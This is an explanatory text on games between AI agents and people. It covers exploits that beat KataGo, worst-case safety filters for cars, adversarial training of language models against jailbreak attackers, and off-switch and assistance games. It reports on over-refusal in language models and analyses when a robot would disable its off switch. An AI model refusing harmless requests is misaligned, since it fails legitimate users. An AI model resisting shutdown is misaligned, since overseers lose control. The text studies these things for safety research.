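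A second adversary, trained against the patched program with 14% of KataGo's training compute, led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The second adversary also beat the original, unpatched KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo lost less often with more search, but the adversary still won 82% of games at 1 million visits and 72% at 10 million, where a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The 82% and 72% figures each come from only 50 games.

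The adversary can beat KataGo but loses to amateurs who would lose to KataGo, so who beats whom does not give a single ranking of Go players.

People can copy the adversary's method. A Go expert on the research team studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time, without computer assistance. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. The adversary itself won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had not trained against. People adapted the method more successfully and beat several other leading programs.

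In August 2026, Ke Jie, the former world champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing messy, foolish-looking moves. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he described people pitting very weak programs against strong ones and then copying the method, even when giving the program nine stones. His account closely resembles the research on this weakness, but he gave no match results, and his claim that he would have beaten AlphaGo with this knowledge is untested.

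KataGo's policy is far from minimax. If the players alternate colours, the value of Go is a 50% chance of winning, by symmetry. An opponent that beats KataGo in 97.3% of such games therefore shows that its exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. This is consistent with von Neumann's theorem, which applies only to exact minimax policies.

The best play in Go remains unsettled even on a 9-by-9 board. KataGo's developers publish tables of its preferred openings at that size, and *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) notes that most lines considered drawn have remained stable, while some evaluations have changed sharply since 2024.

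The danger from such weaknesses depends on whether opponents can study the agent. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting them. But the researchers could train against their own copy of KataGo, and once they published the method, others could use it without a copy.

### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three ways to protect a Go program by training new adversaries against each defended version, as a determined attacker would.

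KataGo's developers had already adopted one defence, which was to start some self-play games from positions with such rings. The share of these games was 0.08% in December 2022 and later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program stopped losing to the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new one that beat the December 2023 version 65% of the time at 4,096 visits and, according to *Beyond the Board*, 27% of the time at 65,536. The developers added positions from these games to KataGo's training, and another adversary then beat the May 2024 version.

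A "gift" adversary exploited a different weakness by getting the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and then lose a larger fight. The adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse when KataGo searched more.

For the next defence, the researchers alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. By the end, it could usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but not the final one, which had used 26% as much computing power as the defended program.

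They also tested whether the network design caused the weakness by replacing KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program still lost to the original adversary in 2.5% of games, and far more often to an adversary trained against the new program.

The table compares the defended programs at 65,536 visits.

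| Defence | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power. But it won only 4% at 4,096 visits, where the original adversary had beaten an undefended KataGo almost every time. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against one fixed attack takes little computing power, and that enough varied examples might protect against all such attacks. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defence.

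Most of the successful adversaries used variations on the same ring. People find the variants about equally easy to handle, but what the networks learned about one did not carry over well to the next. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, lightvector, offers a partial explanation. An early retrained network improved mainly in positions a few moves before the capture. That improvement has to spread to earlier positions through training, so an attacker could still win by making the capture inevitable much earlier.

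Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is at fault, since a program that plays only copies of itself may rarely encounter positions that expose its errors. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods designed to approach an equilibrium more directly. One such method has scaled to Stratego, which has a larger game tree than Go. The researchers did not test whether either approach would protect a Go program.

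Later work on network design has reduced the losses. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), mixed transformer layers with conventional ones. Over 720 games, starting from 24 openings, the ring-making adversary succeeded 23.91% of the time against the mixed network, compared with 70.44% against a conventional one. However, that adversary had not trained against the new design, and each of the three earlier defences also looked much better until it faced a new adversary.

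### How the assumption shapes behaviour

An agent that assumes opposed goals has no reason to look for joint gains, because in its model there are none. By the same assumption, it should reject every deal that a person sincerely proposes, including one that would in fact benefit both. The person presumably prefers the deal to no deal, and in a zero-sum game anything that is better for her is worse for the agent.

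The minimax robot also misses easy gains. Against the striker who always shoots left, it saves 20% of shots, but it could save 60% by always diving left. If she then switched sides, it would save nothing. A designer can compromise by making the robot dive left half the time. It would then save 30% of her shots to the left and at least 15% wherever she shot, giving up 5 percentage points of its guarantee to gain 10 against this striker. This requires a model of the human, and the gain lasts only as long as the model is right.

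How severely an agent punishes mistakes also depends on how its payoff is defined. According to 羊城晚报, AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, so once ahead it played safely rather than trying to extend its lead. KataGo also considers the expected margin of victory, so it keeps trying to gain more points.

Neither aim suits someone who plays for enjoyment or to learn. The goals are then partly shared, as in Azaria's board-game example. A beginner facing a program far above her level may lose every time without understanding why. KataGo's release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), describe how its developers addressed part of this problem by adding a separate network for human-like play, with settings that range from an average amateur's level to very strong play with some human style. Pursuing victory alone would not have produced this, because the strongest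 move is often not one a person would play.

A program built to win can also be a good study tool. Shin reportedly spends more than ten hours a day working with AI, and his moves match its suggestions 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%. While studying, he is the program's principal and wants it to show him better moves. He becomes its opponent when he plays a match against it, although its policy may be exactly the same.

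Designers can check the zero-sum assumption by recording both parties' payoffs. If both do better in one outcome than in another, the game is not zero-sum. The same is true if a person repeatedly passes up a chance to hurt the agent without losing anything herself, unless she missed it. If the payoffs are opposed but the agent's average payoff stays below $v$ over many encounters, its policy is at fault, and someone may have learned to exploit it.

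## Planning for the worst a person might do

Engineers often design a driverless car's safety system as if pedestrians wanted to be run over. The designer first chooses a permitted set, which contains all the pedestrian actions that the car must allow for, such as walking in any direction at up to 2 m/s. If the car's plan avoids a collision under the worst of these actions, it also avoids one under any of the others. Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, give this as a benefit of modelling a person and a robot as players in a zero-sum game.

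Like the minimax guarantee for the robot goalkeeper, this guarantee holds whatever the person wants, provided their actions stay within the permitted set. It covers only safety, so the designer can treat the pedestrian as an opponent when checking for collisions and use a different model of her to plan the rest of the journey.

### Braking for a pedestrian

Suppose a car takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². At a speed of $v$ metres per second, its stopping distance in metres is

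$$D(v) = 0.5v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 5}.$$

At 10 m/s (36 km/h), the car travels 5 m before it starts to brake and another 10 m while braking, so it needs 15 m to stop.

A pedestrian is standing at the kerb 10 m ahead, and the designer assumes she might step into the car's path at any moment. The car must therefore be able to stop within 10 m. Setting the stopping distance $D(v)$ to 10 m gives a speed limit of about 7.8 m/s, or 28 km/h. The limit is the same for someone reading at a bus stop as for a child chasing a ball, because the calculation leaves out how likely each is to step out.

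The limit falls to 5 m/s when the car is 5 m away and to about 1.5 m/s at 1 m. If the pedestrian stays where she is, the car approaches her more and more slowly and never gets past.

### Reachability and safety filters

When both parties can steer and change speed, there is usually no simple formula for a safe speed. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability handles such cases by treating the encounter as a pursuit. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which one player steers away from a set of dangerous states and the other steers towards it.

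The state $s$ records the physical facts that matter, such as both parties' positions and speeds. The agent chooses a control $a_A$, such as braking or turning, and the person chooses a control $a_H$ from her permitted set $\mathcal{A}_H$. A function $f$ gives the state that follows. The margin $g(s)$ measures the distance from disaster and is negative once disaster has occurred. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, gives the equation for a game that proceeds in steps:

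$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, g(s),\ \max_{a_A}\,\min_{a_H \in \mathcal{A}_H} V\big(f(s, a_A, a_H)\big) \Big\}$$

The value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin that will occur from $s$ onwards if the agent does its best and the person does her worst. To find it, a computer can start with $V = g$ and apply the equation repeatedly. The first pass finds the states from which the person can force a collision within one step, the second finds those from which she can force one within two steps, and so on until the values stop changing.

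In the braking example, $V$ is the distance to the pedestrian minus $D(v)$. If the car is 10 m away and travelling at 10 m/s, $V$ is −5 because the car would overshoot by 5 m.

The agent can stay safe from any state with $V(s) \ge 0$, and these states form the safe set. The remaining states make up the backward reachable tube, from which the person can force a collision whatever the agent does. Bansal and colleagues use the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. The tube then contains the states in which the aircraft are already too close, along with those in which one pilot can no longer prevent the other from coming too close.

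If time runs continuously, $f$ gives the rate at which the state changes, and the equation becomes

$$\min\left\{ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{a_A}\,\min_{a_H \in \mathcal{A}_H} \nabla V \cdot f(s, a_A, a_H),\ \ g(s) - V \right\} = 0.$$

This is a form of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which gives the method its name. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) uses the same equation with a disturbance, such as wind, in place of the person.

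In both equations the person responds to the control the agent has just chosen. Bansal and colleagues explain that this doesn't mean the opponent really reacts that fast. Whatever the agent does, one of the person's permitted actions will be the worst for it, and the agent has to be ready for that action. Randomising therefore doesn't help the agent the way it helped the goalkeeper.

A safety filter applies these results while the agent is running. *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines such a filter as a supervisor that monitors an autonomous system and adjusts its planned actions when necessary to prevent a catastrophe. The simplest filter, which Hu uses, allows the planned action if the next state would have a value of at least $\delta$, a small safety allowance, and otherwise substitutes the action that best preserves the margin. With $\delta = 0$, a car approaching the pedestrian at 10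 m/s would follow its ordinary plan until it was 15 m away, when the filter would start to slow it down.

Solving the equation exactly requires a grid of states whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hu puts the practical limit at about seven variables. In Christie and Losey's driving simulation, an exact solution took more than an hour, and they couldn't compute one for two robot arms with 26 variables. Researchers therefore often train neural networks to approximate the value and the safest action. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) does this for a contest between two robots with 62 observed variables, training each robot's filter against a simulated worst-case opponent. But the training method converges only to a local solution, and an approximate filter doesn't have the exact filter's guarantee.

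### When every path looks unsafe

The car that never gets past the pedestrian has a version of the freezing robot problem. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) quotes the original definition, in which a robot's surroundings become so complex that its planner classes every forward path as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Overcaution can begin well before the robot stops. The paper cites one experiment in which performance became three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot froze only at 0.55.

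Worst-case planning contributes to freezing because the robot treats every place a person could reach as blocked. In a crowd, these areas soon cover the whole floor. Better prediction helps, but *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports earlier arguments that even perfect predictions of each person's path would not solve the problem. People walking close together may leave no gap for a robot, but they may make room if it edges forward. A robot whose predictions ignore this response finds no way through. *Frozone* (2020) likewise reports that the earliest work on the problem held that robots have to model people's cooperation explicitly.

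*Beyond Omakase* (2025), which studies robots that guide blind people, describes freezing as an ongoing challenge. When such a robot freezes, it leaves its own principal, the person it is guiding, standing there.

### Limiting the opponent

The most direct remedy is to remove unrealistic actions from the permitted set. Suppose the pedestrian stands 3 m from the car's path and the designer assumes that she won't move faster than 1.5 m/s. She needs at least 2 s to reach the path. If she sets off when the car is at least 15 m away, the car can stop. If a 4.5 m long car is closer than that, it has less than 19.5 m to travel before it clears her path, which takes less than 1.95 s at 10 m/s. The car can therefore keep driving at 10 m/s the whole way.

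That conclusion depends on the assumed walking speed. If she runs at 4 m/s, she reaches the car's path in 0.75 s. If she sets off when the car is 12 m away, the car will still be moving at about 5.5 m/s when it reaches her path, even with full braking.

Christie and Losey let the designer choose how far the opponent may depart from a prediction. If $\hat w$ is the person's predicted sequence of actions, the robot plans for the worst sequence $w$ that satisfies

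$$\lVert \hat w - w \rVert^2 \le \lambda.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the robot relies entirely on its prediction, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches full worst-case planning. In simulations with one to ten people who didn't always walk straight to their goals, a larger $\lambda$ reduced collisions but made the robot take longer routes. The right value depends on how much delay is acceptable to avoid a collision, which the mathematics doesn't determine.

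### Adjusting the limits during an encounter

A fixed limit is the same for attentive and distracted people. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a robot should instead monitor how well its model fits the person. If her actions look irrational under the model, the robot treats this as evidence against the model and predicts a wider range of actions. The method was demonstrated on a quadcopter flying around a person.

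Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, combined this idea with reachability. Their car assumes that the probability of a human driver's actions $\mathbf{a}_H$ depends on her reward $R_H$:

$$P(\mathbf{a}_H) \propto e^{\beta R_H(\mathbf{a}_H)}$$

If $\beta$ is large, the driver almost always chooses the action with the highest modelled reward, and if it is 0, she chooses at random. Her reward also depends on the car's actions, so the model can represent a driver who slows down to let the car merge. The car uses her behaviour to update its estimates of $\beta$ and of whether she is leading or following. It then discards her least likely manoeuvres and solves the pursuit game with the rest. When its predictions fail, the estimate of $\beta$ falls and more manoeuvres become plausible enough to include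 again.

They tested this on a simulated roundabout, with 20 encounters for each type of driver. When the driver behaved as modelled, the full worst-case system overrode the car's planner in 23.3% of time steps, and the adaptive one in 4.7%. With a distracted driver who ignored the car, the rates were almost equal, at 42.1% and 41.7%. No collisions occurred, but 20 collision-free encounters are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%.

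Two further tests removed parts of the system. One version relied on its model without checking the fit, and it collided in 25% of encounters with the distracted driver. The other checked the fit but assumed that drivers don't respond to the car. It overrode the planner in 24.7% of time steps even when the driver was willing to make room, which supports the argument that robots need to model cooperation.

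Hu's filter adjusts the permitted set according to who the person might be. In the test, a car meets someone crossing a highway who may be on foot or on a Segway and may be heading for any of nine places. The car tracks the probability of each possibility and prepares for the actions the person could take under any possibility above a threshold. The permitted set shrinks as the car rules possibilities out.

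Over 1,000 trials against an opponent trained to cause failures, this filter kept the car safe 94.3% of the time and let it finish 99.8% of the time. A filter that always prepared for every physical action kept the car safe 77.7% of the time and let it finish 37.6% of the time. An exact worst-case filter could not fail from inside its safe set, so this one's failures presumably came from the neural approximation or from trials that started outside that set. The comparison is therefore between two trained approximations and is only weak evidence about exact worst-case planning.

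The opponent also learned to exploit the car's inference by moving in ways that kept the probabilities nearly equal, so the car couldn't tell in time what it was facing. In a separate set of 20,000 trials, the person's actions fell outside the inferred set in 475, and 338 of those ended in failure. Of the other 19,525 trials, where the inference was right, only 100 failed.

Hu responded by using the filter only when a classifier predicts that the inference will hold. This reduced failures from 438 to 107 per 20,000 trials and raised the certified safety level from 97.34% to 99.21%, but the car has to reject about 5% of starting situations and hand control to a human driver or a more cautious filter. The certificate is also weaker than the original worst-case guarantee, because it applies only to encounters with the one opponent used in the tests.

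After deployment, a designer can check the permitted set by recording how often the filter intervenes and how often people act outside the set. Frequent interventions when people would have made room suggest that the set is too wide, while actions outside it show that it is too narrow. These records need regular review because people may start taking advantage of a cautious car.

### Training language models against an attacker

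Developers of language models face a similar choice. Most users make ordinary requests, but some disguise harmful ones to get past a model's safeguards. Developers can prepare for disguised requests by training the model, called the defender, against a second model that plays the attacker.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe this as a zero-sum game. The attacker writes a prompt $x$, the defender writes an answer $y$, and a scoring model gives the pair a reward $r(x, y)$ between −1 and 1:

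$$\min_{\pi_{\text{att}}}\,\max_{\pi_{\text{def}}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

The proof shows that at equilibrium the defender's answer to every prompt scores at least 0, which counts as safe. It assumes that a plain refusal scores exactly 0. The defender could therefore average 0 by refusing everything, so its equilibrium average can't be lower. If its answer to some prompt scored below 0, the attacker would do better by sending only that prompt, so the policies would not be in equilibrium.

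A model that refuses everything also satisfies this guarantee, so Liu and colleagues added incentives to answer harmless requests. Half of the attacker's starting prompts are harmless, and the attacker also wins if it gets the defender to refuse one of them.

In the experiments, a single model played both attacker and defender. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, this training reduced the success rate of disguised harmful requests in the WildJailbreak test from 74.2% to 37.2%. Training the defender on a fixed collection of attacks reduced it only to 50.5%. The model's compliance with harmless prompts from the same test fell from 99.2% to 96.9%. Against an automated attacker that adapted over several turns, the success rate fell only from 76% to 66%, so the trained model was still far from the equilibrium in the theorem.

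*DACE* (2026) attributes such shortfalls to attackers that settle on a few successful strategies and defenders that forget earlier attacks. Like the Go programs, a defender needs testing against new opponents. In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), the initial attacker succeeded 55.81% of the time against an untrained defender. The final attacker succeeded 92.59% of the time against the untrained defender and 49.82% against the final one, so training the defender nearly halved that attacker's success rate. A developer who compared only the first and last pairings would see an improvement of just 6 points.

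### Refusing harmless requests

For a language model, refusing a request is like an autonomous car stopping. It prevents that answer from doing harm, but it also fails the many users who meant no harm, who are usually the people the model is supposed to serve.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests that safety training causes needless refusals because harmful training examples also contain innocent wording, such as a request for help or for a video, which the model learns to associate with refusal. In the models' internal representations, the harmless requests they refused were closer to these phrases than the requests they answered.

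Some defences make models refuse many more harmless requests. Liu and colleagues tested one that almost eliminated harmful answers from a Llama model but reduced its compliance with harmless requests from 92.4% to 0.4%. A test that measured only attack success would have rated this defence highly. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that very conservative defences often refuse safe prompts, especially ambiguous ones, but that the refusal rate also depends on the underlying model.

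Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, try to improve a language model's judgement of ambiguous requests by rewarding it for exploring unsafe lines of thought in its reasoning and then giving a safe answer. They report fewer needless refusals.

### Objectives that are not strictly zero-sum

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that a strictly zero-sum objective, in which the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, makes the attacker's task too easy. The attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good refusal, so the defender learns little about the attacks that matter.

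They instead reward the attacker for getting the defender to confuse the two kinds of request, either by complying with a harmful one or by deflecting a harmless one. Deflecting means giving a safe reply that avoids the request. The attacker, which is a separate model from the defender, must also preserve the meaning of the original request. The table shows their results on WildJailbreak, including their own tests of Liu and colleagues' method.

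| Model | Training | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Original | 69.6% | 100% |
| | Liu and colleagues | 41.1% | 98.4% |
| | Paulus and colleagues | 8.5% | 94.4% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Original | 58.6% | 98.8% |
| | Liu and colleagues | 11.5% | 72.8% |
| | Paulus and colleagues | 6.4% | 69.9% |

The new method stopped more attacks on both models, but the Llama version refused or deflected almost a third of the harmless requests. The Llama comparison may also be unfair to the older method, because Paulus and colleagues retrained it themselves and Liu and colleagues reported 93.6% compliance for their own version.

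The table also doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the zero-sum objective, because Paulus and colleagues also had the judge compare pairs of answers instead of scoring each one separately. When they went back to separate scores for the Qwen model, the attack success rate rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. Much of the improvement therefore came from the change in judging.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) defends the zero-sum objective on the grounds that it stabilises training and prevents both players' rewards from rising together. An attacker and defender with partly shared rewards could, for instance, settle on prompts that are easy for both and from which the defender learns nothing.

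Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, replace the attacker with an adviser. One model drafts an answer, and the adviser, a second model, checks whether it is unsafe or needlessly cautious and suggests changes. The adviser's main reward is how much the first model's score improves after revision. The two models cooperate, but they still train on hostile prompts, so the designer hasn't assumed that users are cooperative.

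This training reduced unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from 39.0% to 4.6% and needless refusals on a test of borderline requests from 45.3% to 9.9%. Ordinary training of a single model with the same reward lowered these rates to 13.2% and 11.9%, so the adviser helped mainly with safety. Putting a separate filter on the original model to block unsafe content cut unsafe answers to 16.0% but raised needless refusals to 48.7%.

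*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies safety filters like those in robotics to language-model agents. Its filter predicts where an agent's actions will lead and corrects unsafe ones instead of just blocking them. In simulated driving, online shopping and assistant tasks, this filter did better than blocking on both safety and task performance. Training it requires a simulator that reliably identifies unsafe outcomes, and many tasks don't yet have one.

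## Building an agent that takes over the person's goal

A safety filter can stop an agent from doing harm, but it doesn't make the agent useful. An agent that works for a person also needs to know what she wants, which she can rarely write down completely. Assistance games are designed for this problem.

### The assistance game

An assistance game consists of:

- a set of states $S$, such as all the possible arrangements of a kitchen
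- a set of actions for the person, $\mathcal{A}_H$, and another for the agent, $\mathcal{A}_A$
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a_H, a_A)$, which give the chance of each next state
- a set $\Theta$ of possible goals, where only the person knows the actual goal $\theta$
- a payoff $u(s, a_H, a_A; \theta)$, which both parties receive
- a starting distribution $P_0(s, \theta)$, which both parties know
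- a discount factor $\gamma$ for later payoffs

The person's policy can depend on $\theta$, but the agent's can depend only on what it has seen. Together they try to maximise

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, u(s_t, a_{H,t}, a_{A,t}; \theta)\right].$$

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) studies an early version, called a hidden-goal Markov decision process. It describes the person by a fixed policy for each goal, so she is part of the agent's environment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes her a second player, who can choose her actions knowing that the agent is learning from them.

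Helping a person is different from copying her. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts her payoffs as its own would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot tries to get coffee for her.

Finding the best pair of policies is easier than in most games with hidden information, because $\theta$ is the only thing one party knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the agent needs only the current state and its own beliefs about $\theta$, not the whole history.

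### Inferring the goal

Each time the person acts, the agent updates the probability of each goal with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid a_H, \text{history}) \;\propto\; P(\theta \mid \text{history}) \times \pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta)$$

Suppose a kitchen robot assigns equal probability to a cook making soup or salad. She takes out an onion, which 60% of soup makers and 40% of salad makers do first. The robot then raises the probability of soup from 50% to 60%.

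The update needs a human model $\pi_H$. Fern and colleagues first assumed that people are more likely to choose actions that bring them closer to their goal, then adjusted the model to each user. They tested it on 12 computer science students in a game where players crossed a grid to fetch an object and had to open a door at every step. An assistant that opened doors for them cut actions by 51% to 55% compared with the shortest unaided route. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant given the goal would have saved 78%. In a cooking game with eight recipes, the savings were 54% to 64%.

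These tasks suit goal inference because people reveal their destination as they move towards it. Fern and colleagues also proved a limit on the number of wrong offers an agent makes in tasks like the door game, where wrong help carries no penalty and the person always accepts useful help. The agent offers the action that fits the largest share of the remaining goals. If the person does something else, their action rules out goals that held at least half of the remaining probability. With eight equally likely goals, the agent makes at most three wrong offers, and with 226 it makes at most seven.

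### Acting, waiting or asking

Helping with the wrong goal often leaves the person worse off. Suppose the robot could dice the cook's vegetables. This is worth +10 to her if she is making soup, but −20 if she is making a salad that needs large pieces. At a 60% probability of soup, dicing is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$ on average, so it is better to do nothing.

The robot could also wait for more evidence. Suppose 90% of soup makers and 10% of salad makers next open the cupboard with the pots. If the robot dices only when she opens that cupboard, the expected value is $0.6 \times 0.9 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 0.1 \times 20 = 4.6$, minus any loss from the delay.

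Or it could announce that it is about to dice and give her the chance to stop it. If she always decides correctly, it gains 10 when she is making soup and loses nothing when she isn't, for an average of 6. If she makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, perhaps because the kitchen is noisy, the average is

$$0.6 \times 0.8 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 0.2 \times 20 = 3.2.$$

| Robot's choice | Expected payoff |
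|---|---|
| Dice at once | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Watch one more action | 4.6, minus the cost of delay |
| Let her decide, if she never errs | 6 |
| Let her decide, if she errs 20% of the time | 3.2 |

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used the same comparison to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. Let $U$ be the action's unknown payoff to the person and $\pi_H(U)$ the probability that she lets it go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait for her decision is

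$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi_H(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

If she never makes mistakes, she allows the action only when it helps her, so $\Delta$ can't be negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her. In this model, the robot leaves the switch alone because it can learn something about her payoff from her decision, not because it has an instinct for obedience.

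This changes if the cook sometimes makes mistakes. If $p$ is the probability of soup and the cook errs 20% of the time, dicing at once is worth $30p - 20$ and letting the cook decide is worth $12p - 4$. The robot should therefore ask only if $p$ is between about 33% and 89%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, when people are imperfectly rational, the robot has to be uncertain or it will disable its switch. But uncertainty isn't sufficient, since a robot that is 95% sure of soup would still go ahead without asking.

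An agent sometimes shouldn't let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. If a person's choice had nothing to do with the payoff of the agent's action, deferring to her would be no better than leaving the shutdown to chance.

The robot's confidence therefore has to match the evidence. If it is 95% sure when it should be 60% sure, it dices without asking and loses 2 on average, when asking would have gained 3.2. If it is 60% sure when it should be 95% sure, it keeps asking and gains 7.4 instead of 8.5. Designers can't rely on making an agent doubt everything to keep it safe, because that also makes it less useful.

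In the off-switch game, the robot learns only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. The cook example shows why, because the robot would rather watch the cook than ask her if she errs 20% of the time and waiting lowers the payoff by less than 1.4.

Some actions help whatever the person's goal is. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two ways of acting under uncertainty in a puzzle game with doors, keys and gems. One assistant picked the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals, which kept both likely goals within reach. The other picked a goal at random, weighted by how likely it believed each goal to be, and pursued it, sometimes making the alternative unreachable.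 However, in one puzzle where the goal inference was wrong, the first assistant failed and the second sometimes helped.

### Why people teach and agents should notice

Since both parties receive the same payoff, the person benefits when the agent learns quickly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot making paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1 - \theta$. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

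Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so she slightly prefers staples. If she were alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that took this at face value would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if the robot weren't there, so it rules out deliberate teaching. In a simulated navigation task with 500 different sets of payoffs, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots learned better from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that simply maximised the demonstrator's payoff. The teachers were algorithms that knew how the robot learned, which human teachers usually don't.

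*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) calls an agent pragmatic if it reads people's actions as attempts to teach. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows what can happen when an agent reads those actions literally. In its example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have already stacked two blocks. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall one needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places one block, then the robot places one.

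Let $b$ be the robot's initial probability that she wants the wide shape. If she places a block at the side, a literal robot reasons that everyone who wants the wide shape would do this, along with half of those who want the tall one. Its new probability is

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If $b$ starts at 20%, it rises only to 33%, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. Placing her block on top would only make the robot certain that she wants the tall one. Whenever $b$ starts below a third, she cannot get the wide shape built.

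A pragmatic robot also considers what the person would have done if she had the other goal. If she wanted the tall shape, she would place her block on top, because then even a literal robot would be certain of her goal. The pragmatic robot therefore concludes from a block at the side that she wants the wide shape, whatever it believed before.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint result if each goal has its own signalling actions and the person loses nothing by using them. Checking these conditions and computing the robot's response is about as fast as planning for a known goal. The office-supplies example fails the second condition because the person gives up 0.02 to send her signal.

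The theorem also assumes a perfectly rational person who signals as the robot expects. Suppose 20% of people want the wide shape, and each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong block is worth −1. The table gives the average payoff for people who signal and for people who place their block as if they were alone.

| | People signal | People act as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
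| Pragmatic robot | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The pragmatic robot does worse with people who don't signal, because it misreads half of those who want the tall shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that its responsiveness is still an advantage, since it gives people more control over the outcome. That is true once a person knows how to signal, but a newcomer may not share the convention that links actions to meanings.

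*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects more broadly that assistance games leave out some of the hard parts of communication. In the mathematical solution, a person might simply send the agent the parameters of her payoff function in an efficient code, and both could then plan as usual. Real people don't know those parameters and have no such code.

### Solving a large assistance game

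Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games with only about ten or twenty possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and only the person can see the plan. Both gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 for each mistake.

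The first assistant, trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, was no help. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The score also depended on the simulated person's moves, which made it hard to tell whether the assistant's moves had helped.

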